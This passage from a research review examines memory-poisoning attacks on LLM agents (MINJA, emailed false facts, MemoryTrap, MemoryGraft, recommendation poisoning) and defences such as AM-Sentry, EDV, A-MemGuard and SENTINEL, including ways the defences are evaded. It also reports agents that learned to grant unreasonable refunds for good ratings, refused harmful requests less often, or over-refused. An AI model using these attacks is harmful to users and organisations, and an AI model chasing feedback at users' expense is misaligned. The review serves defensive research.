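To test this, Ahad and colleagues applied three methods from Who&When, a toolkit for finding which agent caused a failure and at what step, to 64 cases of confirmed harm. The binary-search method attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, which is the result reported in the abstract. The all-at-once method attributed 32 cases to memory and the other 32 to the model. The step-by-step method returned "ambiguous" in every case. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company that got an ambiguous result would retrain the model anyway, but they did not test how companies respond.

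They also offer a proof that audits of the model cannot detect the attack. According to the proof, any logs from a sound model with a poisoned memory could also have come from a misaligned model with a clean memory. They replace the poisoned document with harmless filler that the system retrieves just as often, and assume that nothing in the log reveals the difference. But they define the log to include the retrieved text, so an auditor who reads it would see a policy calling for customer numbers in one log and filler in the other.

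An auditor could also run the model with an empty memory. A misaligned model would still include the identifier, and a sound one usually would not. The proof therefore convinces only auditors who look at outputs and ignore what the agents read.

Ahad and colleagues propose using a similar comparison to find the cause. Their system reruns the task with one document removed at a time, starting with the one agents retrieve most often, until the harm stops. It repeats each run three times and takes the majority result. The system identified the poisoned document in 21 of 24 cases where the harm was reproducible, and flagged no document in 14 clean cases. These figures come from the sixth version of the test, after the researchers changed the number of repeats and replaced one document. The method could also miss harm that several documents cause together, because removing any one of them might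 not stop it.

In the three missed cases, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the poisoned document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in memory from earlier sessions. Deleting a false memory may not remove its effects once it has influenced other memories the agent has written.

### How far the policy experiment reaches

The experiment shows that a false policy can enter a shared store and change what several agents do. The evidence is weaker for the claims about how common and lasting the problem is. All five models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and a real company's store would hold far more than 90 competing documents. Ahad and colleagues also wrote some of the documents to match the queries of all three agents, although they describe an attacker who does not know those queries.

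The test of duration used 14 documents selected for their strong effects and ran for 20 sessions on four models. The share of outputs without the identifier fell to 19.3 per cent of its starting level within five sessions and then stayed about the same. Randomly chosen documents might have done less damage.

It is also unclear how convincing people found the documents. Three annotators rated the automatically written ones for plausibility and worrying content. The researchers kept documents with an average rating of 2.5 or less for worrying content, but on the printed scale, 1 means highly concerning and 5 means no concern. Either the printed scale is reversed or the researchers kept the documents that worried the annotators most. The annotators did not rate the 30 documents that the researchers wrote themselves.

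Ahad and colleagues cite Microsoft field data as evidence that 31 organisations were caught in the cycle of retraining. Those 31 were companies that had planted prompts in other people's assistants, so the data include no example of a company retraining a model by mistake.

### MINJA and six older memories

Conversations can also plant false facts in an agent's memory. MINJA, a query-based attack from 2025, works on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker's queries lead the agent to store a false connection, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. A doctor who later asks about the first patient gets the second patient's results. The original study reported adoption rates above 95 per cent, and attack success above 70 per cent on most datasets.

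In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). They suspected that MINJA had succeeded so often because the agent's memory was nearly empty, so they added six legitimate memories before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many memories the agent retrieved. The table gives attack success in per cent.

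| Memory before the attack | Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62 | 52.94 |
| Six legitimate memories | 3 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Six legitimate memories | 5 | 20 | 13.33 |
| Six legitimate memories | 10 | 38 | 27.27 |

The legitimate memories helped partly because the agent retrieves the memories whose queries need the fewest character changes to match the new one. A doctor's question about a patient is closer to earlier honest questions about that patient than to an attack query, which also mentions someone else's number. Raising the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference when the agent retrieved only three memories.

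The last two rows used four attack queries. With six legitimate memories, that makes about ten entries, so an agent that retrieved ten was reading nearly all of its memory. The attack still succeeded less often than it did on an empty memory, which suggests that correct examples help even when the model also reads the false memory.

This setting is more realistic than an empty memory but still far from hospital conditions. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and expect the attack to be much harder in a system with millions of records. But that depends on whose records they are, because a patient who arrived this morning has no earlier queries to compete with the false one, however many the hospital holds about other people.

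Their results also raise doubt about the kind of risk scoring Forcepoint proposes, because a defence based on trust scores gave 54 poisoned entries the highest possible score when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### False facts by email

MINJA's attacker has to talk to the agent, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies attackers who can only send the agent's user an email or a calendar invitation. In one of the paper's examples, a message reports that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the email to the attacker. Genuine messages often report such changes, so the wording is little help in detecting a false one.

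Torres and colleagues gave five memory systems the emails, meetings and deadlines of a simulated working week. They then tried 16 attacks on each system, repeating each attack five times, with four models. The agents stored the false content in about 98 per cent of trials and acted on it in about 60 per cent.

The memory systems Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform what they read before saving it, sometimes lost the false content. ExpeL was also the least likely to act on it, with rates between 28 and 63 per cent depending on the model. Torres and colleagues explain that ExpeL presents memories as examples of past work, which carry less authority than facts. But ExpeL still followed 92 per cent of ordinary prompt injections.

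Each attack was written in two styles, one that gave commands and one that politely described a false state of affairs. Tools that look for commands are poorly suited to catching the second style. A detector that asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection caught 85 per cent of the commands but only 6 per cent of the descriptions. DataFilter, a model trained for the same job, caught no attacks in either style.

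### What the email defence costs

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, examines a memory before the agent stores it and again when the agent retrieves it. They tested three levels of strictness for storage. The most lenient asks a model only whether the memory would be useful. The intermediate level has a model score the memory and accepts it if

$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

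where $u$ is how useful the memory seems, $r$ is how reliable it seems, $o$ is how well the model can identify and trust its origin, and $t$ depends on the type of memory. An instruction has a $t$ of 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0.

These values make the intermediate level weak against false facts. A changed address from a completely unknown sender gets a danger score of 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1, far below the limit of 0.6. If the address seems essential, its usefulness alone contributes 0.6, which is enough for the system to accept it even with a reliability of zero. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this level let through 70 to 84 per cent of the attacks.

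The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any memory that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model then checks for signs that the message manipulated the first. This level admitted 15 per cent of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. When the check at retrieval was added, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded from start to finish on those three models, and about 20 per cent on Llama.

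In tests with the A-Mem memory system, the defence lowered the agent's score for matching the reference answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. On Llama, the defence also blocked many legitimate memories. As with Self-Evolving Defense, the loss could be larger than average on legitimate cases that resemble the attack, which here are honest changes of address. The strictest level also needs up to two model calls for each candidate memory, and the check at retrieval adds more.

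Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. They tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, but an attacker who knew the checklist could write messages to satisfy it.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that storing less and rewriting more is not enough by itself to protect a memory system. The paper's attack targets systems that extract only what seems important and then reword it. These systems tend to keep names and closely connected statements intact, and the attack exploits this. It succeeded in up to 95 per cent of trials.

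### MemoryTrap and recommendation poisoning

Researchers have also demonstrated memory attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. One of the better-documented cases is MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

According to a summary on daily.dev, the MemoryTrap attack began when a developer installed a software package. An installation script wrote text into the agent's memory file, which then applied to all of the developer's projects. The attack differs from the travel page and the false policy because the agent did not have to find the text plausible before it was stored. The later effect was similar, though. Cisco reports that the agent recommended insecure ways of handling passwords and keys as good practice and gave no warning.

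Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that carry the most authority with the model, so the fix gives stored text less authority, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. A Cisco researcher writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls this the right fix for the path his team found, but warns that other tools may still treat their memories as trusted by default.

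The best evidence of real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) found many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants through buttons that offer to summarise a web page. The button opens the user's assistant with a request already typed in, part of which asks the assistant to remember a certain company favourably. VPNCentral's *AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks Target Assistant Memory* reports that Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and describes the companies as legitimate businesses seeking promotion.

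Microsoft found that companies try this, but the published counts don't show how often an assistant stored the recommendation or later repeated it. The prompts contain explicit requests to save something to memory, so an assistant could block many of them by refusing such requests when they come from links. Checking whether the claims are true would help less, because a claim that one supplier is the best is an opinion.

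Successful attacks may be hard to count. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. A manager who receives a biased recommendation in March has little reason to connect it with a button she clicked in February.

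## Independent review before a lesson is stored: Execute-Distill-Verify

Agents also draw wrong lessons when no outsider misleads them. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a customer's flight change with a travel certificate, which the airline does not accept for changes to an existing booking. The agent doesn't recognise this rule, so it keeps trying. Each step looks reasonable to the agent, and when it reviews its own work, it may count the attempt as a success. It could then store a lesson such as "reorder the steps and try the certificate again" and repeat the mistake with the next customer.

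Zhu and colleagues call this the self-confirmation trap. Let $c(\tau)$ be 1 if an attempt $\tau$ was really correct and 0 if it was not, and let $v(\tau)$ be 1 if the agent approves the attempt as a source of lessons. An agent is in the trap when this probability is high:

$$P(v(\tau) = 1 \mid c(\tau) = 0)$$

Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent is more likely to approve a wrong attempt when one model both does the task and judges the result, because the misunderstanding that caused the error also keeps the model from noticing it. Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), divides the work between several models.

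### A refund that earned a high rating

Two earlier studies measured what agents learn when nobody attacks them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes in an agent that improves itself. In one test, a simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to link refunds with good ratings. This one episode was enough to cause the collapse, though ten test requests can't show how common such collapses are.

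For a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and feedback, and then a new request. The agents often repeated whatever had earned good feedback before, even when it harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, the agents responded unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test measures how readily models follow a misleading history but doesn't measure how often real agents acquire one.

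Memory also weakened an agent's refusals. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4 per cent of these requests, down from 99.4 per cent. The attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so in the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor carried out the request.

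A one-line instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently brought refusals back up to 66.9 per cent. In the 40 cases, it reduced unsafe responses to 51.4 per cent.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this effect more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Findings of ACL 2026). They let agents learn only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful ones. When the agents used workflows prepared in advance from the harmless tasks, the attack success rate rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

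Longer inputs alone can change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the retrieved lessons with the same amount of extra text in the agent's standing instructions. In this experiment the agents learned as they worked, and GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 51 per cent with lessons and 38 per cent with longer instructions. The added text included clarifications and constraints that could themselves make an agent more careful. In the household tests, the added text lowered Claude's rate from 30.1 to 26.8 per cent.

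Annotators then examined cases in which the lessons had changed a safe response into an unsafe one. Many involved a step that was valid and harmless where the agent had learned it, such as lighting something in a household task, but dangerous in the new setting. In other cases, general advice on getting things done was enough to cause the change. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, the lessons had instead fixed the format of the agent's output, so it could now complete a harmful task that it had previously failed to complete.

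When agents also stored refusals, their harmful behaviour rose less, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal, a problem Self-Evolving Defense also had after learning from an attack.

### Who sees what in EDV

EDV uses a pool of different models, three in the experiments. For each task in the learning phase, it picks two at random as executors and makes the third the distiller, which writes the lessons.

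1. **Execute.** The executors attempt the same task separately. Together they produce four attempts for comparison.
2. **Distill.** The distiller compares the attempts and chooses the best, putting compliance with the rules first, then accuracy, then efficiency. It writes up to five lessons, each based on something that happened in the logs and stating a context, a risk and an action.
3. **Verify.** The executors return as reviewers and vote on each lesson. Their instructions tell them to reject by default and to approve only specific, useful lessons that the evidence supports.

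| Role | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | The task and the results of its own actions | How to do the task |
| Distiller | The attempts of both executors | Which lessons to propose |
| Reviewer (a former executor) | The proposed lesson, its own attempt and, where relevant, the definitions of the tools | Whether to approve the lesson |

The reviewers are independent of the lesson's author, but they have just done the task the lesson comes from. They judge the lesson against that task and vote without trying it on another one.

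A lesson enters the shared memory, which every model can use, only if both reviewers approve it. If only one approves, the lesson goes into that reviewer's private memory. If both reject it, EDV discards it. For a new task, the system chooses the model with the best record on similar tasks. It searches the shared memory first, then that model's private memory if the shared one does not return enough. In the experiments, EDV only added lessons, so a bad lesson that passed the vote would stay.

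### Gains over other systems

Zhu and colleagues tested EDV on customer service ($\tau^2$-bench), software tool use (MMTB) and website use (Mind2Web). They compared it with ReasoningBank, in which one model writes its own lessons, and with single models that had no memory. Two other baselines used all three models without stored lessons. In "Judge", a model chose among their outputs, and in "Router", each task went to the model with the best record on that kind of task.

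The table gives success rates in per cent. For systems that used only one model, it gives the result for the best of the three models. The Mind2Web columns are from that benchmark's test on new tasks.

| System | Customer service | Tool use | Web steps | Whole web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.6 | 52.34 | 38.31 | 3.84 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.9 | 53.67 | 42.01 | 5.55 |
| Judge | 81.5 | 54.79 | 35.14 | 3.06 |
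| Router | 83.5 | 55.96 | 40.28 | 4.37 |
| EDV | 86.6 | 58.10 | 43.17 | 4.76 |

EDV leads in the first three columns but not in the last, where ReasoningBank completed 14 of 252 tasks and EDV completed 12. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the systems, and the models could complete at most 24.21 per cent of tasks in full because they could choose only from a short list of items on each page. Still, the paper's claim that EDV consistently beats its baselines is too strong.

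Router is the most useful comparison because EDV also sends each task to a suitable model. EDV beats Router by 3.1 points in customer service and 2.14 in tool use, which is a rough estimate of what the stored lessons add.

### Which part of the review helped?

In the retail part of the customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues built the system up one piece at a time.

| How the system made its lessons | Success (%) |
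|---|---|
| One model did everything, with no review | 83.3 |
| The same model reviewed its own lessons | 83.2 |
| A different model reviewed them | 84.5 |
| Two executors, with an executor writing the lessons and executors reviewing | 85.9 |
| Two executors, with a third model writing and reviewing | 87.1 |
| Full EDV | 88.6 |

Self-review made no difference, which is consistent with the self-confirmation trap. A separate reviewer added only 1.2 points when it had just one model's work to review. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reviewer needs to compare several attempts before it can find deeper errors. However, the first three rows all used MiniMax-M2.1, while the others rotated among three models, so some of the later gain may come from the change of models. The last step, moving the review from the distiller to the executors, is a cleaner comparison. It added 1.5 points, although the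 table gives no error ranges.

People who inspected the stored lessons also rated EDV's as more correct than ReasoningBank's (4.41 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale) and less potentially harmful (0.51 versus 1.08 on the same scale). ReasoningBank did best when it retrieved one lesson per task and got worse with more, while EDV kept improving up to three.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added false but coherent lessons, such as incorrect payment rules, until they made up 10 per cent of ReasoningBank's memory. ReasoningBank's retail score fell from 82.5 to 77.2 per cent. That is slightly below the 78.1 per cent scored without any memory by GLM-4.7, apparently the model used in this test. The false lessons did not go through EDV's review, so the result does not show whether the reviewers would have caught them.

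Before deployment, EDV uses four attempts, a comparison and two reviews for each learning task, whereas a simple agent would make one attempt and write its own lesson. After deployment, EDV needed 24.5 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than ReasoningBank on retail tasks. That figure excludes the tokens used to build the memory, so whether EDV uses fewer tokens overall depends on how often the agent reuses its lessons.

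### When every reviewer saw the same outage

Zhu and colleagues did not test EDV against an attacker or on records that are correct but unrepresentative, so we can only infer from its design how it would handle the shop's refund.

Suppose two executors handle the refund request during the outage. Both find the sales system down, get the manager's approval and pay. The distiller compares their attempts and proposes "refunds need no receipt". Each reviewer checks the lesson against its own attempt, where refunding without a receipt was right, so both could reasonably approve it. The formal definition of the trap concerns wrong attempts, so it doesn't cover this case, where both attempts were right and the error is in applying the lesson to other days.

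EDV compares different models on the same task, so it can expose one model's misunderstanding. In the flight example, an executor that paid by credit card would show what the others had missed. Checking the refund rule requires comparing the outage with an ordinary day, and attempts at the same request can't provide that comparison, even when very different models make them.

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves a bad lesson 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve it 9 per cent of the time. If the same misleading case causes both mistakes, that figure could rise to 30 per cent, at which point the second reviewer adds no protection. Private memory weakens the protection further because it stores lessons that only one reviewer approves. With unrelated mistakes, this happens another 42 per cent of the time, so the bad lesson ends up in some memory 51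 per cent of the time. In the retail tests, the system consulted private memory in 31.8 per cent of tasks.

EDV's instructions could still help. The distiller has to state the context of each lesson, so it might write "during an outage" and keep the scope condition. It also ranks compliance first, so if the shop's written refund policy is among the agent's instructions, the distiller or a reviewer might notice the conflict. The same policy might have exposed the link between refunds and ratings that the agent learned in Shao and colleagues' simulation. The policy would be less useful against the problem Zhao and colleagues found, where each lesson is sound and does harm only when a harmful request arrives.

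An attacker using Obsessive Experience Poisoning would have to get the lesson past several models, but all of them would read the same stories. Of the defences Wang and colleagues tried, the most similar to this one was debate between agents, which weakened their attack but did not stop it.

Adding checks to make review stricter also adds chances to reject a sound memory, an effect that *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of checks at the point of storage, calls "accumulated verification noise". Asking reviewers whether a lesson generalises is also not enough by itself. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that includes this question among its four criteria, but its verifier scores a lesson from the record of the task that produced it, which for the refund rule comes from the afternoon of the outage.

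EDV could address this with a scope check. Before voting, each reviewer would apply the proposed lesson to a few tasks from other days, much as the broadness-check gate tests security rules against new requests. The shop could get the correct outcomes for those tasks from its written policy or from past refunds that staff had checked.

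## Comparing a memory with other memories: A-MemGuard

Execute-Distill-Verify compares several attempts at the same task, so it can't compare the shop's outage with an ordinary day. The agent's memory often includes records of ordinary days. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that compares the memories an agent retrieves for a request and drops any that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. This consistency check runs when the agent uses a memory, not when it stores one.

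The defence is meant for records that look harmless alone and mislead only in combination with a particular task. One example is the advice to always prioritise emails that look urgent. This suits most office work, but when a phishing email arrives, it leads the agent to handle the attacker's message first. A validator that checks only the advice has no basis for rejecting it. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which detectors built on language models missed 66 per cent of poisoned memories. They also warn that the agent may save a mistake caused by such a record as a success and treat it as a precedent, which makes further mistakes more likely.

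### Five memories of refunds

Suppose the sales system is working and a customer without a receipt asks the shop's agent for a refund. The agent retrieves five memories. For each one, a model works out how to answer the request using only that memory, then summarizes its reasoning as a short chain of people, things and the relations between them.

| Retrieved memory | Reasoning it leads to |
|---|---|
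| No receipt, but the agent found the purchase by card number | Find proof of purchase, then refund |
| No receipt, but the agent found the order by email address | Find proof of purchase, then refund |
| The customer showed a receipt | Ask for proof of purchase, then refund |
| No receipt and no purchase on file, so the agent refused | Refuse unless there is proof of purchase |
| No receipt during an outage, and the manager approved the refund | Refund without proof of purchase |

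Four of the chains depend on proof of purchase but the fifth does not, so A-MemGuard treats the fifth memory as suspect and leaves it out of the agent's input. The agent then looks for the purchase before paying.

In general, the system keeps the memories

$$\mathcal{M}_{val} = \{m_i : S(\rho_i, P) \le \tau\}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the chain from memory $m_i$, $P$ is the set of all the chains, $S$ measures how far a chain deviates from the others, and $\tau$ is the largest deviation the system tolerates.

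In the main version, a language model judge replaces the score and threshold. As described in the paper, the judge writes a consensus plan from all the chains and then decides whether each chain agrees with it. In the printed prompt, the judge instead assesses all the chains at once for consistency with the request, consistency with one another, and safety, so the defence also includes a content check. The safety question seems to matter little, because removing it raised attack success only from 36.17 to 38.30 per cent in one test.

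Two versions that needed less computation did worse. One measured each chain's distance in meaning from the average of the set, and the poisoned memory still reached the agent every time at all five thresholds. The other grouped similar chains and dropped any that fitted no group. At two settings it removed every poisoned memory, but accuracy on ordinary tasks was only 38.3 and 42.1 per cent. At a setting where accuracy was 66 per cent, poisoned memories reached the agent about half the time.

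### A second store for mistakes

When the judge flags a chain, A-MemGuard saves it as a lesson in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with these lessons. If it finds a similar one, it shows the model that lesson with a warning not to repeat past mistakes, and the model revises the plan.

This should keep the agent from using one error as a precedent for another. But nobody confirms that a flagged chain was wrong, so a correct chain flagged by mistake also becomes a lesson.

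### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Wei and colleagues tested the defence with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using two methods of searching memory, DPR and REALM. Each agent retrieved four memories per request. The first attack was AgentPoison. The table gives attack success in per cent, first without A-MemGuard and then with it.

| Model and search method | Health records, at retrieval | Health records, final result | General questions, final result |
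|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2.13 | 100 → 36.17 | 36.00 → 23.25 |
| Llama, DPR | 100 → 2.12 | 100 → 36.17 | 48.14 → 42.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2.13 | 100 → 12.77 | 28.18 → 17.99 |
| Llama, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6.38 | 53.84 → 34.37 |

*A-MemGuard*, accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, claims in its abstract to cut attack success by over 95 per cent. That figure is for the retrieval stage in tests on health records. The final results are weaker, especially on general questions. As in AgentPoison's original tests, some of the remaining failures may have causes other than the attack.

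The second attack followed the method of MINJA. On exam questions, A-MemGuard reduced its success rate from 66.7 to 25.6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent with Llama. The benefit varied by topic, and for attacks on questions containing the word "patient", the success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell only from 80 to 70 per cent.

A-MemGuard raised accuracy on ordinary tasks in four of eight settings, compared with no defence, and lowered it in the other four. The largest fall was from 83.0 to 71.3 per cent, for the health-records agent with GPT-4o-mini and DPR. The three other defences had lower accuracy than A-MemGuard in every setting. On health records, A-MemGuard roughly doubled the tokens used per task, from about 3,600 to 7,800.

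A-MemGuard's results with newer models are uneven. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, tested it on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On general questions, A-MemGuard cut the MINJA attack's success rate from 45.60 per cent to zero with Haiku, but only from 90.80 to 68.57 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini. On one set of hospital records, it cut the rate with GPT-5.4-mini much further, from 90.71 to 14.44 per cent. Liu and colleagues were comparing A-MemGuard with their own defence and may not have tuned A-MemGuard as carefully as its designers would.

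### MemoryGraft's forged successes

A-MemGuard relies on most of the related memories being sound. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the agent's memory is malicious, because an attacker who added more would risk detection. But the judge compares only the memories that the agent retrieves, and bad memories can be far more common among these than in the whole store.

MemoryGraft, the attack by Srivastava and He, shows how large the difference can be. It plants forged records of past success for the agent to imitate. The attacker cannot edit the memory directly, but supplies a document that leads the agent to save these records when it processes the document during normal work. Each record presents an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a data check, as validated and safe.

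The experiment used a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. Its memory held 100 ordinary records and 10 forged ones. The agent searched by shared words and by similar meaning, then combined the results, so either search could retrieve a forged record. Over 12 everyday requests, 23 of the 48 records it retrieved were forged (47.9 per cent), although forged records made up 9 per cent of the memory.

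That leaves, on average, about two forged records among the four retrieved for each request, so neither side has a majority. Treating each memory as an independent draw gives an estimate for a group of five. If 9 per cent of retrieved memories are bad, three or more of the five will be bad for about 0.7 per cent of requests. If 47.9 per cent are bad, this rises to about 46 per cent of requests. The bad memories would also have to share an error to form a consensus, and MemoryGraft's shortcuts differ from one another.

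The figures come from a small test. Srivastava and He wrote the 12 requests and supplied all 110 records, so an agent with thousands of its own memories might retrieve fewer forgeries. They measured only retrieval. They claim that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they did not count how often. Such imitation is likely, given the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues observed.

Unlike the refund record, the forged records are false and give bad advice, so a content check can work well against them. The auditor did so in Wang and colleagues' tests. Srivastava and He propose two other defences but tested neither. One is to sign each record of a task the agent actually completed, and the other is to rank risky records lower in the search.

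### When three of the five share an error

In the example of the customer without a receipt, suppose it is an ordinary day but three of the five retrieved memories now come from the afternoon of the outage. The reasoning chains from those three memories lead to a refund without proof of purchase, and the other two lead to a request for proof. If the judge follows the majority, it drops the two memories that fit an ordinary day, and the agent gives the refund. A-MemGuard then saves "ask for proof of purchase" as a mistake to avoid. This lesson may stop the agent from asking for proof the next time it plans to, even if the memories it retrieves that day are sound.

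This can happen without an attacker. A search for "refund without a receipt" tends to return memories from the outage, because the agent handled many such requests then. Retrieving more memories may help. With Llama and DPR, raising the number retrieved from four to eight cut AgentPoison's final success rate from 36.17 to 4.25 per cent. But this helps only if the extra memories are mostly sound, and a busy afternoon could easily produce eight bad examples instead of three.

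A system could instead count the three outage refunds as one piece of evidence, because their dates show they come from the same afternoon. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das use metadata in a related way against attackers who coordinate entries from several accounts. They argue that the metadata reveals this coordination even when the content does not.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested an adapted A-MemGuard on cases closer to the refund problem, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When every record was true and described a success, but the set of records encouraged the agent to apply a practice too widely, the defence reduced attack success only from 70.4 to 66.1 per cent. When the manipulation was to keep an unrepresentative selection of true records, attack success rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.9 per cent. The defence helped more when the manipulation was in the order in which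 the agent learned from its records, reducing attack success from 56.8 to 21.4 per cent.

### SENTINEL's checks on stored reasoning

Some agents also store accounts of their own earlier reasoning and decisions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied forged versions of these accounts and found that consensus checking failed once false entries were in the majority. It proposed a defence called SENTINEL, which examines the way an entry is written and its stated source.

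SENTINEL has five layers. The first rejects entries containing openly unsafe phrases. The second labels each entry by its declared source and assigns it a distrust score based on that source. The third rejects entries whose distrust score is too high. The fourth scans for further suspicious patterns and combines them with the distrust score into a risk score.

The fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, examines anything that resembles a record of the agent's reasoning. It looks for five signs of forgery:

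- an entry from outside that claims to be the agent's own reasoning
- a claim to more past cases than the memory holds
- an unusual density of stock phrases
- an implausibly perfect record over many cases
- a format typical of forged entries

Each sign gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the guard rejects an entry if

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} 0.2\, s_i > 0.5$$

Two signs can contribute at most 0.4, so an entry has to show at least three. The guard uses fixed text patterns instead of a language model, and it checks each entry in less than a millisecond.

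Karamchandani and colleagues tested it on three kinds of agent. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (three models) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Question answering | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Shopping | 48 | 38 | 0 |

On health records, the Reasoning Guard alone was as effective as all five layers together, and without it the attack succeeded every time. SENTINEL also rejected none of 326 legitimate entries, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Most of those entries came from agents that had started with clean memories. An agent with years of genuine, trouble-free work might write entries that look more like forgeries.

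The zeros are less reassuring than they look because Karamchandani and colleagues drew the list of stock phrases from their own attack's templates, so they tested the guard on the kind of text it was built to recognise. In a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the entries, the guard gave no significant protection. They suggest adding a language model that checks the meaning of each entry's claims, but this would make every write slower and more expensive.

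SENTINEL would also accept the outage refund, because the agent did process it and an honest account of the outage and the manager's approval has none of the five signs.

### The exception the agent needs

Six months later, the sales system fails again. A customer without a receipt asks for a refund, and the agent retrieves the original five memories, four from ordinary days and one from the first outage. This time the outage memory is the most useful, because it shows that the agent can ask the manager, but it is also the outlier. If the judge drops it, the agent is left with only memories of looking up purchases in the sales system, which is down.

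The lesson store could make matters worse. On the ordinary day, A-MemGuard had flagged the outage memory and saved the reasoning chain based on it as a mistake. Even if the agent now thinks, on its own, of asking the manager, its plan resembles that lesson, so the model receives a warning against it.

Wei and colleagues do not measure how often their defence discards a true exception, but one example in their paper includes a similar loss. The agent has four memories for a question about what is essential to the security of a society, and the judge keeps two. It correctly rejects a planted instruction. It also rejects a memory that sovereignty matters in political security, because that does not answer the question directly, though nothing in the memory is false. The judge evidently assesses relevance to the question as well as agreement.

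When Wei and colleagues removed the lesson store but kept the comparison, accuracy on health records fell to 38.29 per cent, from 63.83 per cent with the full defence. An agent with no defence scored 62.5 per cent. They do not explain the drop. The comparison may remove useful memories, and the lessons may partly make up for the loss.

A-MemGuard justifies its approach mainly by arguing that malicious memories lead to recognisably different reasoning. It compares the links between people, things and actions extracted from benign and malicious interactions in 17 kinds of work, and reports that on average less than 1 per cent of the links occurred in both groups. But it does not report how many links two groups of benign interactions would share. If benign records of different tasks also share few links, a low overlap shows that a memory is unusual but not that it is malicious.

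The judge would be more likely to keep the exception if it compared the conditions behind each memory as well as the conclusions. The sales system was working in four of the refunds and down in the fifth, so the five memories do not conflict, and the agent could follow whichever matches the current situation. A-MemGuard's chains make this comparison difficult because they link people and things in sequence and have no fixed place for a condition such as "while the sales system was down".

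## Trusting a memory by its source

A-MemGuard judges a memory by how well it agrees with other memories, so enough bad ones can override the good ones. A defence can avoid this by giving each memory its own trust score. Three designs published in 2026 base that trust on the text, on the writer's past behaviour, or on the channel the text came through. A fourth, Proof-of-Execution Memory, checks a memory against a log of what the agent has done.

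### Scoring the text

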